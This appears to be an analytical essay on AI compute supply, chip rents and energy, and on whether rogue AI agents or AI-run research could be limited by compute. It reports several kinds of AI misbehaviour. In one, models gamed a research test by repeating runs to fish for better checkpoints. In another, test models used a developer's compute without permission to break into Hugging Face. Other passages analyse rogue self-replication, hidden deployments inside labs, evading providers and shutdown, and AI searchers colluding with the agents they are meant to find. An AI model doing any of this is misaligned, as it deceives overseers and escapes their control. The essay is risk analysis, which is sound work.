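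Memory is already scarce enough to affect other products. The market research company IDC estimates that long-term supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. It expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026 and to fall further in 2027, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). AI companies have so far been able to outbid phone makers, but as their share of the memory grows, less remains for them to buy.

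Electricity delays data centres more than it raises their costs. At 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI's hardware drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At American retail prices of 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about 20 cents an hour, compared with around $1.30 to $1.60 an hour to rent the chip on a long contract in 2025. The delays come from waiting for a grid connection, so many developers install gas turbines on site. According to Ostrovsky, xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days this way. However, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* found from satellite images that many such projects were still at an early stage.

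Money may prove the tightest limit. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, a level Dean had expected only in 2027. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that by the third quarter the five largest cloud companies were on course to invest more than their operations bring in, so they would have to borrow or use up savings. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and financing of this kind makes trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread.

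The developers that rent these chips are also spending heavily. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the same quarter, compared with about $6.8 billion in all of 2025 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Growth can continue at this pace only if investors keep tolerating losses or customers pay much more.

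### China's share

Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Based on the count for the end of 2025, China's share would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, which is slightly more than OpenAI was using but is split among many companies. Dean forecasts China having about 12% of the world's chips and increasingly pooling them in a single national project. With that pooling, China could match one leading American developer, but not several combined.

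The gap is wider at the largest sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's biggest AI data centres has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. China's total in the count by country excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Dean thought these companies used about half of the chips in the countries he grouped as the rest of the world. Many of those chips were in Malaysia and Singapore.

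### Agents are taking a growing share

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, and most users have not yet switched to them. OpenAI's staff, who have easy access to the company's coding agent, Codex, use it to generate 99.8% of their output tokens. The share is 63% at other organisations that use OpenAI's products and 16.5% among individual users (Axios, *AI agents are here for real this time*, 2026). If customers start using agents as much as OpenAI's staff do, demand for computing power will keep rising even if no one new signs up.

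OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median number of tokens each active user inside the company generated rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026.

OpenAI has also published what its research agents cost, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. Tunguz (2026) summarises the figures in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* In mid-August 2026, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per researcher workday, and a typical researcher had four running at once. The median researcher's daily inference bill rose from $14 in late March to more than $600 in mid-August, when a tenth of researchers spent more than $7,000 a day. People still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Willison (2026)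 noticed that much of the rise began in late July, and guessed that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model led OpenAI to use more computing power.

These agents probably still use only a small share of OpenAI's hardware. At an illustrative $2 per H100-hour, $600 a day pays for about 12 H100s running around the clock, and $7,000 pays for about 146. If 900 researchers on a team of 1,000 spent the lower amount and 100 spent the higher, their agents would need about 26,000 H100s, or 3% of the roughly 900,000 that OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025. The real share is smaller if the bills are at customer prices, which include a profit margin. But after another 40-fold rise like the one between March and August, the agents would need about a million H100s, more than that entire fleet, and would compete for hardware with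 the experiments they are meant to run.

The wider market shows a similar imbalance. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens with a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year. Demand is much harder to measure, but both Google's token count and an estimate for all providers have been growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continued for two years at constant prices, demand would grow almost nine times as much as supply. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI estimates included about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. By the lower of the two definitions of a workday, that was already equivalent to one AI worker per employee.

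Long conversations make the shortage worse because they need more memory. Epoch AI modelled Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which coding agents can easily reach, they could generate only 500 million. If each AI worker generates 1 million tokens per workday, the chips could support 1.7 billion workers with the shorter prompts but only 43 million with the longer ones. The estimate treats every request as new text, so agents that reuse cached text would do better. Even so, large estimates of the AI workforce based on chat traffic should be substantially lower for long tasks.

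### Electricity for a mass workforce

AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State at peak demand, according to Ostrovsky. All data centres, including those that do not run AI, use around 1.5% of the world's electricity (Our World in Data, *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*, 2026).

As a rough estimate based on GPT-5, an AI workforce equal to a billion people would need 67 million H100-equivalents and about 73 gigawatts, before cooling. This assumes that each chip runs 15 workers and draws 1.1 kilowatts, and that each worker uses 2.7 million tokens per workday. At 10 million tokens per workday, the workforce would need about 270 gigawatts. For comparison, American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025, and Ostrovsky estimates that AI data centres in the United States could reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if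 the trend continues.

Another estimate starts from the energy used per request. The Our World in Data article cites the International Energy Agency's figure of about 50 watt-hours for a request to an agent that reasons at length. If a billion people each made ten such requests a day, the chips would draw about 21 gigawatts on average. Both estimates assume current hardware, and newer chips do more work per watt.

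Electricity would therefore not prevent an AI workforce of that size, although building the power supply would take years. Some of the capacity may already exist, because grids are built for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Ostrovsky notes that the American grid could accommodate 76 gigawatts more if data centres cut their annual use by 0.25%, all of it during those hours. Such cuts are hard to make because data centre owners want to run their machines all the time.

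### Outbidding other users

Byrnes argued that a company whose AI workers earn more than their chips cost could outbid other users. At Epoch AI's median of 15 workdays a day, one chip does five hours of human work every hour. If that work sells for $20 an hour, the chip earns $100 an hour. A developer could pay many times the current rent and still make a profit, while a company using the same chip to choose adverts would probably have to give it up.

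In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. At the full $15 billion, Anthropic would be paying $5.70 per H100-hour if the deal covered only Colossus 1. If the Colossus 2 share were equally large, the price would be about $2.85, still roughly twice what long contracts cost the year before. Epoch AI reports that chip rental prices across the industry had risen by around 30% by May.

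A developer can run more copies of its AI by outbidding other users for chips, but the world's supply limits the increase. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about a ninth of the chips in operation, so renting all of them would have let it run nine times as many copies. In a more realistic example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's chips between them, and their computing power grows a third faster than the world total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power every year, the industry would have to more than double its already enormous investment annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

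This supports Karnofsky's main scenario, in which people run many copies of the AIs because it is profitable. It also suggests that a growing share of the world's chips would run models from a few developers. That would make coordination between copies easier than if hundreds of different models shared the hardware.

### When cheap copies become expensive

But bidding for chips also raises their price. For anyone who rents,

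**cost ratio = rent per chip-hour ÷ value of the work the chip does in an hour**

With rent at $2 and work worth $100, the ratio is 0.02, and each copy can pay for itself and 49 others. As more buyers discover this, they bid up the rent. A rent of $10 makes the ratio 0.1, and a rent of $50 makes it 0.5. Competition can keep pushing rents up until they match the value of the least valuable work still done on a chip. The value of the work would also fall as AI workers multiplied. If the price of an hour's work dropped from $20 to $5, a chip would earn $25 an hour instead of $100, and a rent of $10 would make the ratio 0.4.

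Rents are still far below $100 an hour, which suggests that customers do not yet value most of what the chips produce at close to professional wages. Some of the output is casual chat, and people have to check much of the rest. The ratio would rise mainly once AI could do valuable work reliably enough for companies to buy all they could get, which is also when the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would be trying to expand.

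Higher rents would affect owners and renters very differently. A company that owns its chips pays only about 20 cents an hour for electricity, plus maintenance, whatever the market rent. It gives up income when it uses a chip itself, and a profit-seeking company would take that into account. An AI that had gained control of the company's hardware would have no reason to. Scarcity therefore does little to stop a takeover that begins inside a large developer or cloud company. It is much more of an obstacle for AIs that have to earn money and rent chips on the open market. Even a small group of them would pay a price set by the richest companies in the world. (Whether they could get chips without paying is a separate problem.)

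In a gradual disempowerment scenario, a shortage of computing power would slow the change but could make the result more unequal. While chips are expensive to rent, many people remain cheaper than AI and keep their jobs, which give them some influence. Most of the profit from AI labour would go to the owners of the chips, and five companies own 71% of them. High rents would give these companies more money, which Kulveit and colleagues fear they would use to influence the law.

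Scarcity would probably affect mostly the newest and largest models. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, everyday users would move to smaller models, while the largest would go to uses that justify a high price, such as coding. A 30% rise in rents, or even a doubling, is small beside a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given ability. An AI that needed the best available model would therefore face rising prices, but the abilities of models from two years earlier might still be cheap.

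Chip rents could also fall sharply. If investors lost confidence in AI, companies would order fewer new chips, but tens of millions would already be installed. Owners in financial trouble would rent them out for anything above the cost of running them. Fewer new chips would mean a smaller AI workforce in later years, but until then a buyer with little money, human or AI, could afford to run far more copies of an AI than during the boom.

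## Whether an AI acting without permission could obtain enough computing power

An AI that acts without its developer's permission has to find its own hardware. In Karnofsky's small-start scenario, it begins with a few copies on servers it has broken into. This is an example of rogue replication, in which AI agents run copies of themselves on computers without authorisation and pay for or seize more.

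METR analysed this threat in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, divides what an AI would need to do into four parts: earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies on new machines, and adapt to changes in conditions or security measures. METR found no decisive barrier at any stage. It treated a rogue population as dangerous once it had more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Its researchers disagreed about whether agents would ever reach that size, and METR gave this threshold lower priority than other dangers. That ranking is easy to defend, because rogue agents would have to compete with companies running similar or better models on far more chips. An AI able to win that competition could probably do as much harm from inside a company, without needing its own chips.

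*The AI Risk Spectrum* estimates that an agent would need a time horizon of weeks, compared with about two hours for GPT-5. Newer models have much longer horizons, so lack of skill is a weaker safeguard than it was in 2025. Hardware costs might still limit such agents.

### The rent on 10,000 chips

In late November 2026 an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A year's rent for the whole fleet would be

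10,000 chips × $2.95 × 8,760 hours = $258 million

The table shows what that would buy, using Epoch AI's estimates of how many AI workers each chip can run. The last column assumes an hour of work sells for $20.

| Workers per chip | Workers on 10,000 chips | Rent per hour of human work | Share of the work that must sell to cover the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (low) | 8,000 | $10.60 | 53% |
| 15 (median) | 150,000 | $0.59 | 3% |
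| 625 (high) | 6 million | $0.01 | 0.07% |

In the median estimate, the agents would need only 3% of their time to earn the rent for their computing power. The workforce would be about 15 times the staff of the leading AI companies but would use only 0.05% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The median is probably too favorable for agents, because long prompts cut the chips' output 40-fold in Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6. A drop that large would raise the rent to about $24 per hour of work, so agents charging $20 would lose money. Reusing cached text would recover some of the lost output.

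Even with enough money, an AI might not be able to get the chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s without a long contract as sold out from February through April 2026. Longer contracts typically require 25% in advance, or about $65 million for 10,000 chips over a year. An established company can borrow that sum, but an AI with no legal existence would have to save it or find a human backer.

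An AI that stole computing power would pay no rent, but the owner would lose income. At $2.95 an hour, each H100 brings in about $26,000 a year, so the theft of 10,000 chips would cost their owners about $258 million a year. An owner with a waiting list of customers has a strong reason to find out why some of its chips are in use but earning nothing, though small thefts might go unnoticed for a long time.

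### Why scattered chips do less work

A frontier model also needs many chips to run at all. At half a byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone require 18 of them. Operators usually rent H100s in servers of eight, which makes three servers the practical minimum. Those 24 chips would have about 520 gigabytes left for working memory, enough to run 21 copies of the model with a million tokens of context each, or more copies with shorter contexts. Renting the three servers costs $52,000 a month, regardless of how many copies are running.

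*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) likewise concludes that a rogue frontier model would face barriers that smaller models do not. The model would have to obtain or recreate its own weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware.

The chips also have to exchange data quickly. One way to divide a model is to give each server a few of its layers, so that every token passes through the servers in turn. Suppose a model has 10 trillion parameters, a quarter of them active, spread over 20 servers of eight H100s. If each server sends the next a list of about 33,000 numbers per token, at one byte each, a connection of one gigabyte per second can carry 30,000 tokens per second. That is more than the 1,600 to 9,600 the chips could process at 5% to 30% of their rated speed. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, closer to what a home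 might have, the limit falls to about 380 tokens per second, between a quarter and a twenty-fifth of what the chips could process.

Network delay is a separate problem. If the servers are in different cities, each transfer takes 50 milliseconds, and each token requires 20 transfers, a copy can write only one token per second. At that speed it would need a month to generate the 2.7 million tokens that correspond to one human workday at Epoch AI's median. Speculative decoding might make it several times faster. The operator could keep the chips busy by running many copies at once, but every copy would still be slow. A scattered network could therefore be useful for many independent jobs, but it would be poorly suited to running an AI that has to respond quickly to events.

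A small model that fits on one graphics card avoids these delays altogether, but it is also less capable.

Running a model can be expensive even on a few good chips in one place. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) reports on a company that tried to save money by hosting a DeepSeek model itself. Renting the four H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, cost $13,200 a month, about twice the company's bill for Anthropic's Claude. The company also could not beat DeepSeek's own price for the same service. Large providers have an advantage because requests from thousands of customers keep their chips busy.

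### Competing with legitimate AI

A rogue AI's profit therefore depends on what *other AIs* charge as well as on human wages. Let k be the rogue AI's cost for a piece of work divided by an efficient provider's cost, and m the market price of that work divided by the same provider's cost. The rogue AI makes money only if

**m > k**

If competition has pushed the price down to twice an efficient provider's cost, and scattered hardware makes the rogue AI's costs three times that provider's, the rogue AI loses a third of everything it spends. While few companies know how to use agents well, finished work may still sell at close to human rates, which could be 10 or more times an efficient provider's cost. But a rogue AI would have no obvious way to keep legitimate businesses from offering the same service and bringing the price down. It could escape this competition if it was much more capable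 than any AI for sale, or if it earned money in ways that legitimate companies avoid.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out the conditions for an agent that funds itself. Its revenue must cover inference, other computing, storage and transaction fees, and it can pay for another copy only once its savings exceed a "replication budget". The agent also has no legal identity, which makes ordinary banks hard to use.

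The time it takes to save that budget determines how fast the population can grow:

**time to double = replication budget ÷ (revenue − running costs)**

If setting up another group of 24 chips costs as much as three months' rent, or $155,000, a group that earns $100,000 a month has $48,000 left after rent and can pay for a second group in a little over three months. At that rate, growing from 24 chips to 10,000 takes nearly nine doublings, or about two years and four months. If each group earns $60,000 a month instead, it takes more than 13 years. Both figures assume that no group is shut down. If one group in ten were shut down each month, the number of groups would shrink at the lower income and still grow at the higher one, but at about half the original rate.

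These growth rates also have to be compared with how fast everyone else's computing power is growing. If chip sales keep growing at their recent pace, 10,000 H100-equivalents will be less than 0.01% of the world's total by the end of 2027.

### Agents that run on other people's models

An agent can avoid most of these costs if it doesn't host a model. *Personality self-replicators*, a post from March 2026, considers agents like those built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf over long periods. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, hold the instructions and personality that distinguish one such agent from another. The program sends these files to a model that somebody else runs, then carries out the actions the model chooses. To replicate, the agent only has to copy its files to another server and start the program there. Even with its history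 and notes, the agent might take up a megabyte, whereas a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, a million times as much.

The agent pays for inference by the token, like any other customer, so it needs no minimum number of chips and benefits from the provider's efficiency. Judging by the company in Downing's report, this may be cheaper than hosting a model. A first copy of the agent could run on a small, inexpensive server.

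An AI acting without permission depends on businesses that can refuse to serve it. The post notes that hosting companies can shut down its servers, model providers can block its requests, and financial companies can stop some of its payments. Security researchers may also find flaws in its software. The model provider seems to be the most important place to intervene for now, because only the most capable models work well as long-running agents and few companies offer them. Providers will be less able to block such an AI as open models improve, since anyone with enough chips can host those.

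Such agents also become easier to notice as their numbers grow. One agent doing a person's work looks like any other customer, but 150,000 of them would use about 400 billion tokens a day, or 2% of OpenAI's daily output for all users in 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI. A provider could hardly overlook an increase that large.

The post compares the likely harm from these agents (scams, spam and wasted computing power) to that of computer viruses, and describes the agents as much less dangerous than a model that can copy its own weights. It presents selection as the bigger concern. Agents edit the text files, and the versions best at spreading and surviving become more common, whatever their creators intended. A half-hearted attempt to remove them could make this worse by leaving the ones that are hardest to find, much as an unfinished course of antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria. But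 edits to the text files cannot make the underlying model much more intelligent, and the agents still have to pay for every token.

### Agents inside an AI company

An AI that already works for a developer has the best access to computing power. By Epoch AI's count, 10,000 H100-equivalents would have been only 0.6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The AI would pay no rent, and the chips would already be linked and running the right software. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. In an incident disclosed in July 2026, models that OpenAI (2026) was testing for hacking ability used a substantial amount of the company's inference compute to get internet access,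 then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

An AI that used a developer's chips wouldn't have to pay for them, but people at the company could switch it off. The developer can also compare the computing power its staff requested with the amount its chips used. Even a comparison accurate to within 1% could miss 10,000 chips out of 1.7 million. A company that buys chips as fast as OpenAI does could lose track of a dangerous amount of computing power unless it checks individual jobs as well as totals.

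### Whether defenders would notice and act

Developers and governments would have far more computing power than any rogue AI population running on 10,000 chips. If OpenAI assigned 1% of its end-of-2025 fleet to finding and stopping such a population, it would be using 17,000 chips. Defenders can also work openly, buy the best hardware and use the newest models.

Shutting down some of a self-replicating AI's servers slows its growth even if others survive, because each additional server needs a supplier, electricity and a source of money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that such measures become ineffective once AI can replicate reliably, which is too strong if the aim is to limit the number of copies. Removing every copy is much harder. *Personality self-replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a family of malicious software. Law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers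 and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. A rogue AI could persist in the same way and harm its victims without ever having enough computing power to threaten a government.

But the defenders' advantage helps little if they do not use it, and most of their chips are already being used to serve customers or train models. A small group of rogue agents may look like one more software business, and a cloud company has little reason to question a customer who pays on time. If the AI moves between countries, no single government can shut it down, and each may expect another to deal with it. The AI can also do more each year with the same 10,000 chips, because better software lets them run more workers and better open models can make each worker more capable.

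Defenders would probably rely on AI for much of the searching. If the rogue agents are copies of the model that is looking for them, and their goals come from its training, the searchers may share those goals and fail to report what they find. Defenders then could not count on most of the computing power that seemed to be on their side. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk, as would having people check some of the results.

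A pause in AI development could increase rogue agents' share of the world's AI labour, because they would not follow an agreement between companies to stop building better models or to run fewer copies. Governments able to enforce a pause could probably track large chip sales and cut off most of the supply to unknown buyers. They would have more trouble controlling chips already sold, and even a small surviving population of rogue agents might discourage governments from keeping the pause in place for long.

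## Whether AI-run research would be held back by a shortage of computing power

In scenarios that end in superintelligence, such as AI 2027 and Aschenbrenner's, AIs first take over AI research. They design better models, which do better research, and years of progress happen in months. A large developer could probably run enough AI researchers for this, since AIs running on a few per cent of its chips could do more work than its whole research staff. But it might not have enough experiment compute, the computing power needed to test their ideas, and faster thinking does not shorten a training run.

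### Why research needs experiments

Researchers usually test a new way to train a model by training one model with the change and one without, then comparing them. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so promising ideas need further tests at larger sizes. In METR's speedrun test, such experiments took most of the budget.

If a company hires ten times as many researchers but buys no chips, each researcher can run only a tenth as many experiments. They can make up for some of this by choosing experiments more carefully or trying ideas on smaller models first. But each additional researcher adds less than the one before, because the most useful experiments are already running.

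Economists often describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be the compute for experiments, L the research labour, and γ (gamma) the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. Then

**research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company minimising the cost of its research will use about σ% more compute per researcher. With a fixed number of chips, adding labour can raise research effort without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a limit if σ is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), so more labour always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before.

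For example, let γ be 0.5 and start with one unit of each input. If labour grows a hundredfold and compute stays fixed, then

- with easy substitution (σ = 2), effort = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √100)² ≈ 30
- with poor substitution (σ = 0.5), effort = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1 + 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.98

| Growth in labour, compute fixed | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
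| 1,000-fold | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

At σ = 0.5, research can never go more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers join. But the ceiling can be much higher at other elasticities below 1. With the same weights, it is about 32 times at σ = 0.83 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. At 32 times the speed, ten years of progress would take about four months.

### The split in AI 2027

Dean projects that the leading developer will have about 15 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027, and will use 35% of them for experiments and only 6% to run the AI researchers. The rest goes to generating training data (22%), training runs (20%), customers (13%) and monitoring (4%). Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 4% of its computing power for experiments and 1% for research automation.

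Dean keeps the AI researchers' share of the company's compute at 6% throughout 2027 because a larger share would leave too few chips for their experiments. The share for experiments rises from 14% in the first quarter to 35% in the last. Because the company's total compute also grows, experiment compute increases about fivefold within the year.

AI 2027 therefore allows for the bottleneck, but it still assumes very large gains in speed. It expresses these as progress multipliers, where a multiplier of 4 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as four weeks without it. The last two columns of the table show how much research labour each multiplier would require, relative to that of human researchers using the same chips, if γ is 0.5 in the formula.

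| Quarter of 2027 | Dean's multiplier | Labour needed, σ = 1 | Labour needed, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 16 times | 9 times |
| Second | 10 | 100 times | 28 times |
| Third | 50 | 2,500 times | 170 times |
| Fourth | 2,000 | 4 million times | 7,800 times |

By the end of 2027 the scenario's copies could do the work of 2.2 to 22 million people, or 2,200 to 22,000 times as much as a research staff of 1,000. If σ is 2, the labour needed for the last multiplier falls within that range. If σ is 1, the available labour is too small by a factor of 180 to 1,800. To close that gap, the AIs would have to be much better than people at choosing experiments, which a superintelligence might be. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, no amount of labour would achieve even the first multiplier.

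### Whether better algorithms could take the place of new chips

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model tracks "effective compute", computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. As developers train models with more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of all tasks. It then speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute again. Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and his median estimate was about three years. But the number of chips keeps growing in that model, so it leaves open what would happen if the number stayed fixed.

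Davidson and others at the research organisation Forethought later took up that case. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the first AIs able to automate AI development fully might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, without any new chips. Better algorithms give the developer smarter AI researchers and let the same chips run more of them, so research can keep expanding after the supply of chips has stopped growing. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, rely on this feedback loop in their case for a period of very fast technological change.

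Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this loop into an equation. If A is the quality of the algorithms,

**improvement in A per year = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ**

Here θ (theta) is a constant, φ (phi) describes whether progress gets easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. Once AI can replace human researchers, a higher A also means more research labour. On fixed chips, progress then keeps accelerating only if

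- φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1, when σ is exactly 1
- φ > 1, when σ is below 1

If φ is 0.5, λ is 0.7 and γ is 0.5, the left-hand sides are 1.2, 0.85 and 0.5, so the explosion happens only with easy substitution. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then cause an explosion without AI.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimates of the first condition for three subfields of AI research, using a ratio r, equivalent to λ ÷ (1 − φ), which must be above 1 for the acceleration to continue. The central estimates are all above 1, running from 1.2 to 1.9. But if σ is 1 and compute has half the weight, labour contributes only half of r, so the range falls to 0.6 to 0.95 and the acceleration would fade. Some models leave out this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence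 Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI and states that it cannot show when a shortage of experiment compute would prevent an explosion.

Forethought considers this obstacle, as well as the months it can take to train each new generation of models. Better algorithms could ease both, because they reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Whitfill and Wu point out that this may not help, because if training becomes ten times as efficient, a developer will probably use the gain to train a better model. An experiment close to the size of that new model then takes up the same share of the chips as before. Experiments that need less compute relieve the shortage only if researchers can keep learning from models far smaller than the best one.

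### One set of data, two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

Their first version measures compute in plain operations and gives σ = 2.58. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would then raise research effort about 35-fold. The second version measures compute in near-frontier experiments, dividing research compute by the compute the company uses for training, and gives σ = −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

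The two versions give different results because the price of an operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As operations became cheaper relative to researchers, companies bought so many more that compute's share of research spending grew, which suggests that compute was replacing labour. But training runs grew faster than prices fell. If an operation costs a tenth as much while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment at 1% of that run's size costs 100 times as much. Whitfill and Wu found that the price of such experiments rose faster than wages and that companies still spent a growing share on them, as they would if their researchers could not do without them.

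The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, when they calculated compute prices another way. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that no good estimate of this quantity exists, but that inputs in other parts of the economy commonly complement each other, so some complementarity is likely here too.

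In an online discussion of the work, Whitfill suggested that the elasticity might also fall over time, in which case progress could speed up sharply for a while and then die down. Past data could not rule this out, because they come from a period when AI did little of the research and labour grew far less than a hundredfold.

Whether a shortage of computing power would hold back AI-run research depends largely on whether small experiments are good enough. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each run used eight H200 chips for up to eight days. Even if every run had lasted the full eight days, the roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025 could have completed them all in about 15 minutes. A large developer will therefore have enough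 computing power for experiments of this size. But Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that the methods would work at larger scale, and if they don't, small experiments could not replace large ones, however many were run.

### What AI researchers achieved with a fixed budget

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether current models could come up with a useful research idea and carry it out. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

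On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after correcting for work outside the rules and for the method slowing down training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models that already knew the human method still did not match it.

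Compute probably did not hold the models back in this test, since they spent part of their budget on uninformative runs. The result is evidence against the idea that 2026 models could run a research programme alone, but much weaker evidence about σ. Measuring σ would require varying the number of researchers and the budget separately, with researchers skilled enough to use extra chips well. An AI that wastes experiments could worsen a compute shortage at first, and a later one with better judgement could relieve it.

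AI contributes far more inside companies, where people still direct much of the work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking how much of its research AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude studied how much AI did in each category, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the level of automation. By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

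That is a very fast rise, even if Claude overrates its own contribution. But the index measures who does the work, and a shortage of chips could hold back research at any level of automation. The 26% figure also doesn't translate directly into speed. If those tasks had taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from chips

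METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the speed of research. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public cannot check the finding about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

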